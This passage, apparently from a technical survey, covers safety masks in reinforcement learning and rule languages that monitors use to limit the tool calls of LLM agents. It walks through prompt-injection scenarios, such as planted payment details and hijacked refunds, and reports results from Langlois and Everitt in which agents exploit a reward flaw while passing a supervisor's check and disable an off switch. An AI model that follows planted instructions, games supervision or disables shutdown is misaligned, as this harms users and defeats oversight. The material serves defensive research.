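With the generator mask, the network outputs numbers z between −1 and 1, and the program computes the action c + Gz. The vector c is the center of the safe set and the matrix G describes its shape, so every such z gives a safe action. The distributional mask works like a mask for discrete actions, except that it limits the choice to the safe set instead of a list of valid actions.

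Stolz and colleagues compared these masks with unmasked PPO and with replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones. In one task, Seeker, an agent must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Two others involve stabilizing quadrotors in two and three dimensions, and in Walker2D a simulated walker must keep its total power within a limit. The table gives the average reward per episode after training.

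| Method | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

The better masks did about as well as replacement on the quadrotors and clearly better on the other two tasks, so the earlier ranking does not hold in general. The differences between the masks are less certain because results varied widely from run to run. From the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues infer that masking has an advantage when the safe set is not too small. Walker2D does not fit this pattern, because masking had its largest advantage there even though only about 8 percent of actions were allowed. However, Walker2D's allowed set was the same in every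 state.

The unmasked agent did so badly in Walker2D because exceeding the power limit ended the episode. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, an unmasked agent scored slightly higher than the agent using the ray mask, but it almost always used more power than the limit had allowed.

Training took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as without a mask, 2.7 times as long with the ray mask and about 170 times as long with the distributional mask. All three masks also require the safe actions to form a single convex set. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side but must not drive straight ahead, no convex set can contain both options and exclude the collision.

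### How training algorithms treat an override

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the Markov decision process to study how agents learn when something changes their actions. It adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent has the learned policy π. Normally this equals π(a | s). A mask is a special case in which P_A is zero for forbidden actions. Because P_A depends on the whole learned policy, it can also describe a supervisor who considers what the agent would do in other states. *Discovering Agents* (2022) clarifies that the agent sees the state when it chooses an action, but not whether that action will be overridden.

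Suppose an agent can take a short route past a supervisor or a longer route without one. On the short route, the agent tries to continue, but the supervisor stops it half the time. It gets a reward of 10 if it continues and 0 if it is stopped, so its average reward is 5. The longer route gives a reward of 8, so the agent should take that one.

Three of the algorithms that Langlois and Everitt studied keep a table of values Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after action a takes effect in state s. After each step, they move the entry for that action toward

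reward + γ × value of the next state

where γ is the discount factor, here 1. They differ only in how they value the next state. At the supervisor, the entry for "continue" is 10 and the entry for "stop" is 0.

- Q-learning uses the highest entry, which is 10.
- Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the learned policy and uses its entry. A trained agent would choose "continue", so this is also 10.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the entry of the action that actually took effect, which averages 5.

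The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, has no such table. It tries variations of the learned policy and keeps those that get a higher total reward.

| Algorithm | Value of the short route | Route taken | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | short | 5 |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | short | 5 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 5 | long | 8 |
| Evolution strategy | 5 | long | 8 |

Policy gradient methods that weight each choice by the rewards that followed it would also value the short route at 5 and take the long one.

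Empirical Sarsa counts only overrides that come after the action being valued. If the supervisor stood at the fork and changed "short route" to "stop" half the time, the failures would lower the entry for "stop", and the entry for "short route" would remain 10, so the agent would choose the short route. An evolution strategy would still take the long one, because it compares only total rewards.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn the behavior that would be best without any overrides. The proof requires every action to take effect in every state again and again, so it does not cover a shield that always blocks a particular action.

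In the main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. It earns 0 points for completing the task in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 point in either place. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. To ensure exploration, 10 percent of the time the agent ends up in the place it did not choose.

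The agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw both there and in the simulation, and were usually caught, averaging −2.6 points. The Empirical Sarsa agent chose the simulation, where no one intervened, and averaged 0.6. The agent trained with the evolution strategy chose reality and exploited the flaw there, but it passed the check because it completed the simulated task without exploiting the flaw. It averaged 2.7 points. Always completing the real task without exploiting the flaw would average 1.8. The results were the same in all 100 runs.

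Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. But ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, and the other two algorithms avoided it. In a test with an off switch, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two disabled it.

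The outcome also depends on which action the program records. If it records the agent's proposal instead of the action that took effect, the entry for "continue" falls to 5, and even Q-learning takes the longer route. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording the proposal and adding a penalty for each intervention, because this gave the best results. That can teach an agent to propose safe actions, but if some states lack supervision, it also gives the agent a reason to enter those states. The quadrotor experiments could not reveal this problem because the safety check applied in every state.

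### When the mask or the model is wrong

A mask that is too tight removes safe actions, and if the best action is among them, further training cannot make up for the loss. If the designer of the water tank assumed an inflow of up to 4 liters per second, the shield would forbid opening the valve above 87 liters, although opening it is safe up to 93. In the extreme case, a mask could keep an automated car parked at the side of the road forever. Zabounidis and colleagues note that mistakes do the most harm when they affect an action that is rarely valid but that the task requires.

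One remedy is to apply an uncertain mask only some of the time. In *CAMEL* (2025), a language model suggests an action, and the mask allows only a range of actions around it. The agent trains partly without the mask so that it does not depend too much on poor suggestions. This works for masks meant to speed up learning, but it would defeat the purpose of a safety mask.

A mask that is too loose allows actions that can cause accidents. If the designer assumed an inflow of at most 1 liter per second, the shield would allow opening the valve at 96 liters. But the true maximum is 2 liters per second, so the tank could receive 6 more liters and overflow.

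Alshiekh and colleagues guarantee safety only for environments that fit the model. When they construct the game, they count any departure from the model as a win for the agent, so the shield allows every action once it detects a departure. This may be when the agent needs the shield most. Learning can still converge, because the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process even with a faulty shield, but it converges to the best behavior that the faulty shield allows.

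The guarantee in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* relies on each safe state leading to another. A single transition that the model does not cover, or a sensor error larger than the assumed bound, can break this chain for the rest of the episode. The paper describes work by Fulton and Platzer that adds a second check that compares observed transitions with the model. In one version, the designer supplies several models, and the guarantee holds if at least one of them is always right.

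When designers estimate the model from data, they can allow for its uncertainty. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) gives the agent a budget for the probability of an accident. Suppose the budget is 0.05, and an action makes a robot slip with an estimated probability of 0.1. After a slip, the probability of an accident is 0.4 even if the robot then acts as safely as possible. The action's estimated risk is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, which is within the budget, so a shield that treats the estimate as exact allows the action.

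If the data show only that the probability of slipping is between 0.05 and 0.2, the worst-case risk is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which exceeds the budget of 0.05. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield uses this worst case. Because the budget applies to the average risk, the shield would still let the agent take the action with probability up to 0.05 / 0.08 = 0.625 if the alternative carried no risk.

The experiments tested both kinds of shield on two versions each of three simulated tasks. With small and medium samples, shields that treated the estimates as correct often missed the required level of safety, although their agents earned high rewards. The worst-case shields met it, but their agents earned less until the samples were larger. In one version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no worst-case shield could meet the requirement. Each measurement of safety used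 only 15 episodes and three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence for the guarantee than the experiments are.

The guarantee holds with 95 percent confidence, and only if the samples come from the environment where the agent will act. Rare events are the hardest to cover. If an event never occurs in 10 trials, the simple estimate of its probability is zero, but a 95 percent confidence interval extends to about 31 percent. After 1,000 trials without the event, the interval still extends to 0.4 percent. Since no number of trials can prove an event impossible, the designer has to supply either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for each one.

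## Writing a rule that depends on the state

A program can compute the shield for a water tank from a model of the tank, but a person or a language model has to write the permission rule for a tool-using agent. The language the rule is written in limits how closely the rule can fit the task. We can compare the languages researchers have designed by supposing that the agent handling the refund is hijacked and will make any harmful call the monitor allows.

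### What each kind of rule lets through

In the table, each kind of rule adds something to the one above it.

| Kind of rule | Rule for the refund | What a hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | use only `list_transactions` and `send_money` | pay a thief any amount, any number of times |
| Conditions on arguments | pay at most 100 euros at a time | pay a thief 100 euros again and again |
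| Counter | pay at most 100 euros in total | pay a thief up to 100 euros |
| Order | list the transactions before paying | list the transactions, then pay a thief up to 100 euros |
| Earlier results | pay one of last week's senders the amount that person sent | refund the wrong sender |

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed a language for conditions on arguments. Each rule has five parts:

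- an effect, which is either "allow" or "forbid";
- the name of one tool;
- conditions on the tool's arguments, such as a comparison, membership in a list or a text pattern;
- a fallback for refused calls, which can stop the agent, ask the user or send the agent a message;
- a priority.

The monitor goes through the rules for the proposed tool in order of priority and applies the first one whose conditions hold. If two rules have the same priority, "forbid" comes before "allow". If no rule applies, the monitor refuses the call. Suppose these two rules have equal priority:

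```
forbid send_money when amount > 100
allow  send_money when recipient in ["Maria", "Tom"]
```

The second rule allows a payment of 50 euros to Maria. A payment of 500 euros to her meets the conditions of both rules, so the monitor refuses it. It also refuses a payment of 50 euros to a stranger, because neither rule applies. Progent includes a checker that warns the author about pairs of rules that can apply to the same call, as these two can.

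Since the user didn't name the sender, the refund rule has to leave the recipient unspecified, so a thief can receive 100 euros. Shi and colleagues address this by rewriting the rules during the task, but at any moment the rules still depend only on the current call.

Such rules can nevertheless stop many attacks. On AgentDojo, rules that the model GPT-4o wrote before the agent's first call reduced the attack success rate from 41.2 to 3.8 percent. With updates during the task and some handwritten rules, the rate was 2.2 percent. The rules probably work because many of the attacks require a tool or recipient that the user's task does not. An attacker who needs only a different recipient for a tool the task already uses is harder to stop.

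A limit on each payment also fails if the agent splits a sum. Suppose payments may total at most 100 euros, and the agent twice proposes to send 60 euros to the same account. The two calls are identical, so a rule that depends only on the call's arguments must allow both or refuse both. Allowing both lets 120 euros leave the account, and refusing both blocks the first payment, which is within the limit. To allow only the first, the monitor has to keep a record of it.

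Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, observed this kind of failure in a running agent. The agent, based on Qwen3-30B, shared calendar information under a limit on total disclosure. Each call was permissible by itself, but the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each call with the purpose of the task, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. With a guard that added up the disclosures, it never did, and this guard blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. The failure rate depends on the model, since an agent based on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

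Omnigent, an open-source program from the software company Databricks, runs agents from various developers and keeps a memory of each session. Zaharia, Nasi and colleagues, in *Contextual Policies in Omnigent*, describe a rule as a function:

(old state, new event) → (new state, decision)

An event can be a tool call, its result, or a message to or from the model. For the limit on payments, the state is the amount spent so far. If that amount plus the new payment is at most 100, the function allows the call and adds the payment to the amount. Otherwise, it refuses the call.

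Counters are useful when an action is harmless once but suspicious in bulk. Zaharia and colleagues give the example of a sales agent that emails one customer or thousands. One of Omnigent's built-in rules keeps a risk score, which rises when the agent does something like search the web or open a confidential document. Once the score reaches a threshold, the agent needs the user's approval to send an email or share a file. A single score is easy to configure, but it combines different kinds of risk. A long series of routine calls can therefore reach the threshold, while a theft early in the session may happen before the score is high enough to require approval.

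Rules can also depend on the order of events. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider wrote such rules as automata, which consist of states and arrows between them. One automaton forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Its two states are "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the automaton from the first state to the second, which has no arrow for sending, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send. For the refund, a rule about order prevents the agent from guessing the recipient before it has looked at the transactions, which catches some errors but hardly slows down a thief.

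To tie the payment to Maria, the rule has to use the results of earlier calls. Omnigent's functions can do this too, because their state can contain any variables. A built-in rule for Google Drive records which documents the agent has created in the session and lets it edit only those. If the agent opens a confidential document, the rule restricts it to editing confidential documents, so that it can't copy secrets into a less protected file. With functions like these, the rule's author has to write code to track the task's progress, while Sapien has a notation for it.

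### Sapien's language

A Sapien rule describes whole sequences of calls. The monitor allows a call if the calls so far, followed by the new one, are the beginning of a sequence that fits the rule. The notation is based on regular expressions, which programmers use to describe patterns in text. Here the patterns consist of tool calls instead of letters. In this list, `a` is a tool, and `A` and `B` are patterns of any length:

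- `a` is one call to the tool with any arguments.
- `a(k=v)` is one call whose argument `k` meets the condition `v`. Other arguments are free.
- `a@x` is one call whose arguments and result the monitor stores in the variable `x`.
- `A . B` is `A` followed by `B`.
- `A + B` is either `A` or `B`.
- `A*` is `A` any number of times, including zero, and `A+` is `A` at least once.
- `A || B` is both `A` and `B`, with their steps interleaved in any order.
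- `1` is the empty sequence, with no calls.
- `defer(g)` is a gap that Sapien fills in during the task.

Interleaving is useful when a request contains separate subtasks. Under `(read_inbox . send_email) || (search_web . post_msg)`, the agent may search the web before, between or after the two email steps, but it can't send the email before reading the inbox. Without the `||` operator, the rule would have to list all six allowed orders of the four calls.

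A condition on an argument is either a fixed value or a predicate, a short Python function that receives the proposed value and returns true or false. Predicates can use the stored variables. In the theory of such patterns, conditions can usually test only whether two values are equal, so a rule can be analyzed in advance. Sapien evaluates predicates only during the task, on actual values, so it can accept any Python code. But this means no program can determine in general, before the task begins, what a rule will permit.

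If the stored call is inside a repetition, the variable holds a list of all the calls and their results. For example, a rule can let the agent read any number of emails and then forward one, with a predicate that requires the forwarded email to be from a certain company and among those the agent has read.

The refund rule could look like this:

```
list_transactions@tx .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(right_person),
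           amount=PREDICATE(right_amount))

def refund_due():
    received = [t for t in tx.result
                if t.incoming and was_last_week(t.date)]
    return received[0] if len(received) == 1 else None

def right_person(value):
    t = refund_due()
    return t is not None and value == t.sender

def right_amount(value):
    t = refund_due()
    return t is not None and value == t.amount
```

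The function `refund_due` finds last week's only incoming payment, and `was_last_week` stands for a simple check of the date. At first the agent can only list the transactions. If the list shows that last week's only incoming payment was 50 euros from Maria, the agent can then call only `send_money("Maria", 50)`. After that the sequence is complete, so the monitor blocks a second refund.

Both predicates refer to the same transaction because each receives only its own argument, so neither can check that the sender and amount belong together. Tiffany and colleagues describe the refund rule more loosely, as allowing a payment only to a sender and for an amount that appear in last week's transactions. If one predicate accepted any of last week's senders and the other accepted any of last week's amounts, a thief who had sent one cent could receive Maria's 50 euros.

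Under the stricter rule, the monitor refuses every refund because the thief's one-cent payment is a second incoming payment. The thief can block the refund but can't redirect it. The user's request has also become ambiguous, since two people sent money. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask the user to clarify such requests before it writes the rule.

Some conditions are too difficult for ordinary code to check. If the user asks the agent to summarize a file and email the summary to Alice, no simple function can check whether the email is a faithful summary. In such cases, a predicate can call a language model to answer a yes-or-no question. The model receives only the file and the proposed email, not the record of the whole task, which gives an attacker fewer places to plant text.

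Text in the file could still mislead this model. But a predicate can only add a restriction to the rule, so even if the model gives the wrong answer, the agent can send at most one email, and only to Alice. An attacker might change what Alice reads, but can't have the file sent to anyone else.

### How the monitor keeps track

Sapien converts each rule into an automaton. A single call becomes two states joined by an arrow, which is labeled with the tool's name, the conditions on its arguments and any variable to store. For `A . B`, Sapien connects the end of the automaton for `A` to the start of the one for `B`, with similar connections for choice and repetition. For `A || B`, it pairs each state of `A` with each state of `B`, so each pair records the progress of both. The refund rule has three states in a row: nothing done, transactions listed and refund paid.

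The state of the automaton isn't enough to decide what the agent may do next, because the predicates also depend on the variables. The monitor therefore works with configurations. A configuration (q, ρ) combines a state q with the values ρ of the variables. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor proceeds as follows:

1. In each configuration, it looks for an arrow from q that has the right tool and whose conditions hold for the values in ρ.
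2. If no configuration has such an arrow, it refuses the call.
3. Otherwise the host runs the call. The monitor moves each matching configuration along its arrow, stores the result if the rule requires it, and discards the configurations that did not match.

There can be several configurations at once because a call may fit the rule in more than one way. Tiffany and colleagues illustrate this with a request to forward an invoice from a company called Acme to the accounting department and to answer a question from Bob. Without its conditions, the rule is

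```
(search_emails@inv . forward_email) || (search_emails@bob . reply_email)
```

In the table, L0, L1 and L2 mean that the agent has completed zero, one or two steps of the first subtask, and R0, R1 and R2 mean the same for the second.

| Call | Configurations after the call |
|---|---|
| none yet | (L0, R0), nothing stored |
| 1. `search_emails("Bob")` | (L1, R0) with inv = search 1; (L0, R1) with bob = search 1 |
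| 2. `search_emails("Acme")` | (L1, R1) with inv = search 1 and bob = search 2; (L1, R1) with inv = search 2 and bob = search 1 |
| 3. `forward_email`, email 9 | (L2, R1) with inv = search 2 and bob = search 1 |
| 4. `reply_email`, email 7 | (L2, R2) with inv = search 2 and bob = search 1 |

After the first call, the monitor can't determine which subtask the search belongs to. The rule allows any search terms because the agent might look for the invoice with "Acme", "invoice" or something else. A person would guess that a search for "Bob" belongs to the reply, but the monitor keeps both possibilities.

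After the second search, both configurations are in the same state and differ only in their variables. The third call forwards email 9, the Acme invoice, which was among the results of the second search. The condition for forwarding it therefore holds only in the configuration where `inv` contains that search. The monitor discards the other configuration and checks the reply to Bob against the first search.

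If the monitor had kept only one configuration and assigned the first search to the first subtask, `inv` would contain the emails about Bob. The monitor would then have blocked the agent from forwarding the invoice, although the agent had done everything correctly. However, the number of configurations can grow quickly when the monitor keeps every possibility. If a rule had five interleaved subtasks that each began with an open search, there would be 5! = 120 configurations after five searches.

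### Other formalisms

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. An action can happen only if the right tokens are available, and it uses them up. A token can represent permission for a single payment of 100 dollars to a company called BillPay. If planted text leads the agent to try to pay Mallory instead, the monitor blocks the payment because the recipient doesn't match the token. It also blocks a second payment to BillPay, because the first one used up the token.

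In this system, tool results can supply values for permissions but can't create them. For the refund, a rule could require the recipient to come from the sender field in the output of `list_transactions`, so a name taken from an email or a payment reference would not count. But every sender on the list would qualify, including the thief who sent one cent. A Sapien predicate can select one particular transaction.

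ToolFence also specifies when a permission counts as used. Its monitor checks and reserves the permission in one indivisible step, because two simultaneous payments could both pass the check if the monitor updated its counter only after a payment had gone through. If the payment definitely did not happen, the permission becomes available again. If the outcome is unknown, it stays reserved.

In tests on AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence lowered the attack success rate from 21.2 percent to zero. When there was no attack, the agent completed 64.3 percent of its tasks with ToolFence and 66.3 percent without it. Nearly four in five attacks failed even without ToolFence, which means many of the attack runs did not test its rules. ToolFence did less well on AgentLAB, a benchmark where the harmful call comes only after a chain of legitimate steps. There it lowered the attack success rate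 from 76.3 to 29.4 percent.

Another approach is to write rules about what tools do instead of naming the tools. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, use answer set programming, in which the author lists facts and rules and a solver works out what follows from them. This example refuses any tool that can run system commands and also has access to the network:

```
deny(Tool) :-
    capability(Tool, shell_exec),
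    network_access(Tool).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the comma means "and". ToolGuardian's rules can also cover combinations of calls. For example, the monitor can block an agent from updating a project on GitHub after it has read a database, even if each action is acceptable on its own, because private records might end up outside the company. One such rule covers every pair of tools where the first reads private data and the second contacts an outside party. These rules need exceptions, since the refund also involves both steps in that order.

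Ravindran and Deochake tested their rules on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with a combination of calls. The rules gave the right answer in all 20. When they removed the parts about combinations, the monitor still handled all 12 single calls correctly but wrongly allowed 4 of the 8 combinations.

This result supports rules about combinations more than answer set programming. The version with these parts removed was written in ordinary Python, and when complete it had also been right in all 20 scenarios. A language model with detailed written instructions had been right in all 20 too. The researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules, so a perfect score mainly shows that the rules work as intended.

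Xiong, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, translate calls to different tools into shared types of action. If a bank offered both `send_money` and `schedule_payment`, one rule about payments could cover them both. The rules use four relations between actions and facts. An action can require a fact, establish it, make it invalid, or observe whether it holds. After a successful action, the monitor updates its set of verified facts:

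new facts = (old facts − invalidated facts) ∪ established facts ∪ observed facts

An action that exceeds what the user authorized is "forbidden". Otherwise it is "ready" if all the facts it requires are in the set, and "waiting" if some are missing. When an action is waiting, the agent can try to establish the missing facts, but each call it makes to do so has to pass the same checks.

For example, a user asks an agent to send the file payroll.pdf to Dora. An attacker has planted an email that gives the attacker's address as Dora's and claims that someone has already verified it. The rule requires a verified recipient, and a claim in an email can't establish that, so the monitor holds the call. The agent then looks Dora up in the contacts and finds a different address, so the monitor forbids the original call. If the monitor could only allow or refuse calls, it would have had to either allow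 this one based on the email or refuse it without telling the agent that a lookup could help.

No attack succeeded against SecureGARD on any of three benchmarks, but the agents completed fewer tasks. With GPT-4o-mini and no attacks, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 67.4 to 58.8 percent. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with unfamiliar tools and changing conditions, it fell from 46.7 to 20.0 percent.

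Most of this security probably comes from cleaning up tool outputs rather than from the rules. Xiong and colleagues traced 477 attacked runs on AgentDojo. In 421 of them, another part of the system had altered a tool's output before the agent read it, and the agent proposed a call that served the attacker's goal in only 38. The monitor refused or postponed such a call in 13 runs. It let one through in 26 runs, but the attacker never fully achieved the goal. When the researchers switched off the reasoning about facts, the attack success rate rose only to 0.21 percent, or one attack in 477.

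### What a monitor can enforce

All of these monitors look at what the agent has done so far and decide whether the next call may run. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. His argument has three steps:

1. The monitor sees one run at a time, so the rule must be a test that each run passes or fails by itself.
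2. The monitor can't see the future. If the calls so far break the rule, it has to intervene even if later calls would put things right, because the agent might stop before making them. The rule must therefore be one that no later call can repair once the agent has broken it.
3. The monitor has to intervene at some definite point, so every run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps.

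A rule with these three features is a safety property. "Never pay before listing the transactions" is an example. If the agent pays first, it breaks the rule at that moment, and nothing it does afterwards changes that.

"The agent eventually pays every refund the user requests" is not a safety property. However long the agent has delayed, it could still pay in the next step, so the monitor can never establish a violation. Schneider gives a similar example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until the customer has received the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

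A deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, but this doesn't always help. Suppose the agent must pay the refund within ten calls of listing the transactions. The monitor can enforce this by stopping the agent after nine calls without a payment. The agent then never breaks the rule, but Maria doesn't get her money. If the deadline is 24 hours, the monitor can't enforce it even by stopping the agent, because the clock keeps running. According to the theorem, every rule that such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, but the 24-hour deadline is a safety property that it can't enforce.

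The theorem applies to monitors that can only block actions. A host that could make its own calls might issue the refund itself, but it would then need the logic to carry out the task.

If several monitors check the same agent, together they enforce all of their rules, so a developer can combine a spending limit with a Sapien rule for the task. Making a rule stricter never violates a safety property. Even a monitor that refuses every call satisfies every safety property, so safety alone doesn't make a rule useful.

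### Rules that concern more than one run

The first step of Schneider's proof excludes some rules about private information. Whether an agent's output reveals a secret depends partly on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, which a single run doesn't show. Pandey and colleagues apply this point to tool-using agents.

In their example, an assistant arranging a meeting may tell others when the user is free, but must not reveal why the user is busy at other times. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting, and the assistant proposes 10 o'clock. In a second run, the user is free at the same times but has a confidential job interview instead, and the assistant proposes 11 o'clock. The user is free at both times, so either proposal is acceptable. But if the assistant's choice depends on why the user is busy, someone who knows the pattern can infer the secret.

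For any two runs t and t′, the rule is

if task(t) = task(t′) and free(t) = free(t′), then output(t) = output(t′)

Here "free" is the information that the assistant may use, and "output" is what it discloses. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that looks at single runs and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this rule. A single run can't break the rule, because its output is always equal to itself. Any alarm about a single run would therefore be false, so this monitor can never raise one. A more capable model would not help, because a single run doesn't contain the necessary information.

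They also showed such pairs of runs to nine language models. When the models judged one call at a time, eight of them never objected in 30 trials. The ninth objected in three trials, but it also objected in one of 30 harmless trials. When the models saw both runs together, eight detected the problem every time and one detected it in 17 of 30 trials. The failure with single calls follows from the proof, so the more informative result is that most models can detect the problem when they can compare the runs.

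It is less clear how often agents leak information this way. In 80 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the assistant, Pandey and colleagues found no leak. An early analysis seemed to show one, but the software had counted a difference in wording as a leak even though the proposed times were the same.

An agent that chooses at random between two free times will often give different answers in two runs without revealing anything. To distinguish this from a leak, a tester must compare many runs, and even then the evidence is only statistical. A monitor could instead block every message after the agent reads private details, but this would also block harmless ones.

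Pandey and colleagues also describe a way to prevent the leak without having to detect it. If the host gives the assistant only a list of free and busy times, its proposals can't depend on why a time is busy. But the assistant then can't use those reasons for legitimate purposes either.

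## Fitting the rule to each task and changing it during the task

A user who types "refund the person who sent me money last week" will not also write a Sapien rule for that request. An administrator could write one rule in advance for everybody. Colleagues can review and test such a rule because it stays the same, but it has to permit whatever any task might require. A language model can instead write a new rule for each request, which usually fits the task more closely. However, the model may misjudge what the task requires, and an attacker who influences what the model reads may be able to make the rule permit more.

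### Rules written for one request

In Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, the model that writes the rule is separate from the agent. It receives the user's request, the tools' documentation, some example rules, and any other data the developer has marked as trusted. In the prototype, the trusted data included usernames, email addresses, and the names of files and folders, but not the text of any email or file.

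For example, suppose Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. Conseca's rule for this request lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids deleting emails. The model writes a reason for each part of the rule. When the monitor blocks a call, it returns the reason so that the agent can try something else.

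The developer has to decide how much information to trust. If the model has the addresses of Alice's team, it can limit the recipients to them; otherwise it has to allow every address at the company. But an email address can be long enough for an attacker to hide instructions in it. An attacker could do the same with file names if Alice saves attachments under the names their senders chose.

In the experiment with 20 tasks, the agent completed slightly fewer under Conseca than without restrictions. Some of Conseca's rules blocked steps that were not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary to it, and the simple agent found no other way to continue.

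Sapien gives its rule writer even less information, only the request and the tools' documentation. Tiffany and colleagues attribute many of its overly strict rules to this. In one test, the user's request mentioned the "London Luxury Hotel". The rule accepted only that name, but the booking system listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Keeping the data away from the rule writer protects the rule from attackers, but the rule then depends on a guess about what the data looks like.

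### Combining several limits

Since a model can write a bad rule, it helps to have limits that do not depend on it. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes a design for companies in which an agent gets a permission only if it passes all of these limits:

- The role ceiling lists every permission that the user's department may ever have.
- The task limit contains the permissions that a classifier, a model trained for this purpose, predicts from the user's request.
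- The list of forbidden combinations names permissions that no agent may hold together.

If an engineer asks the agent to summarize a page of the company's internal wiki, the task limit lets the agent only read the wiki, even though the role ceiling includes a dozen other permissions.

The forbidden combinations address what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can follow a planted instruction and send the private data to the attacker. So if the first two limits would let an agent both read the database and email outsiders, the program removes the email permission.

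ToolGuardian's rules about combinations depend on which calls the agent has made, while Noyan's depend on which permissions it holds. Under Noyan's rules, an agent with permission to read the database could not email an outsider, even before reading it. Noyan's approach is simpler to enforce but blocks more legitimate work. Noyan notes that companies often combine database reads with web requests to their own servers, which a ban on all web requests would prevent.

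An attacker who gets text into the task description could make the classifier grant too many permissions. Even then, the agent's permissions would not exceed the role ceiling or include a forbidden combination.

Noyan has not yet trained the classifier or tested the whole design, but the work contains evidence that such rules are hard to write. A language model invented 600 tasks for employees of a fictional company without seeing the list of 15 permissions. The model then labeled each task with the permissions it needed. In 46 cases, a task needed a permission that the department's ceiling lacked, and all of these tasks were plausible. For example, the ceiling for engineers did not include reading email, although engineers also receive email from outside the company.

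Only 3 conflicts remained after Noyan widened some ceilings, clarified the company's policy on two points and generated the tasks again. The ceilings now fit the tasks better, but they are not necessarily safer, because widening a ceiling always removes conflicts.

People also find it hard to determine the minimum. An expert independently labeled 60 of the tasks and disagreed with the model on about a third. The expert then reviewed the disagreements and found that half were their own mistakes.

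Another weakness of the design is that it fixes the task limit at the start. An agent investigating a technical failure might at first need only to read the report, then learn from it that it also has to read the source code and run part of it. The agent gets stuck if the classifier hasn't granted this access in advance, but granting all of it makes the limit hardly tighter than the role ceiling.

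### When the data decides what to do

*Trident* (2026), a paper on a permission system of the same name, calls such tasks data-dependent and distinguishes them by how much the user leaves to the data. "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" specifies the whole task. "Do what Jane's email says" leaves the whole task to the email, so no rule can always distinguish the user's wishes from an attacker's. Most requests are somewhere in between, like the refund, which names the action but leaves the recipient and the amount to the data.

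The user's request is less specific in the paper's main example. The user's manager, Jane, has forwarded an email from a caterer about a team event. The user asks the agent to do what the email asks for, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done. An attacker has added two lines to the email, one giving new bank details for the payment and the other asking for the list of attendees with their dietary and access needs. A rule that allows only what the user's request mentions may block legitimate requests from the caterer, but a rule that allows whatever the email asks for would also allow what the attacker added.

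Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented a strict solution, CaMeL, in 2025. One model writes a program from the user's request before any model reads the data. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text, and rules about data flow determine which tool calls may use those values. For the refund, the program could list the transactions, find last week's incoming payment and send the money back. A sentence planted in a payment reference could not add a step to this program. But the first model can't write a complete program for the caterer's requests before reading them.

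Costa, Köpf and colleagues' system FIDES, also from 2025, labels data by whether it is trusted and whether it is confidential. A rule can then require, for example, that an agent base its payments only on trusted data. In the traditional form of this method, a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is. If a program makes a choice based on untrusted data, everything it does as part of that choice also becomes untrusted.

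In an ordinary program, this effect is limited because a choice affects only some of the steps. But an agent chooses each step based on everything it has seen. After it reads the caterer's email, its decisions to look up the caterer, make the payment and write to Jane all depend partly on that email. These steps all become untrusted, so the rule blocks the payment even if the account is correct. Labels can only become more restrictive during the task, and after a few steps the agent can do hardly anything. Security researchers call this label creep.

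FIDES hides untrusted text from the model that plans the task and lets a separate model answer restricted questions about it. The plan can remain trusted only as long as the planning model does not read the hidden text. However, the planning model usually has to read the caterer's email to decide what to do about it.

### Letting the data change the rule

Progent takes the opposite approach and rewrites the rule during the task. After each tool call, the system goes through two steps:

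1. A language model decides whether the rule may need an update. It sees the user's request and the call, but not the result.
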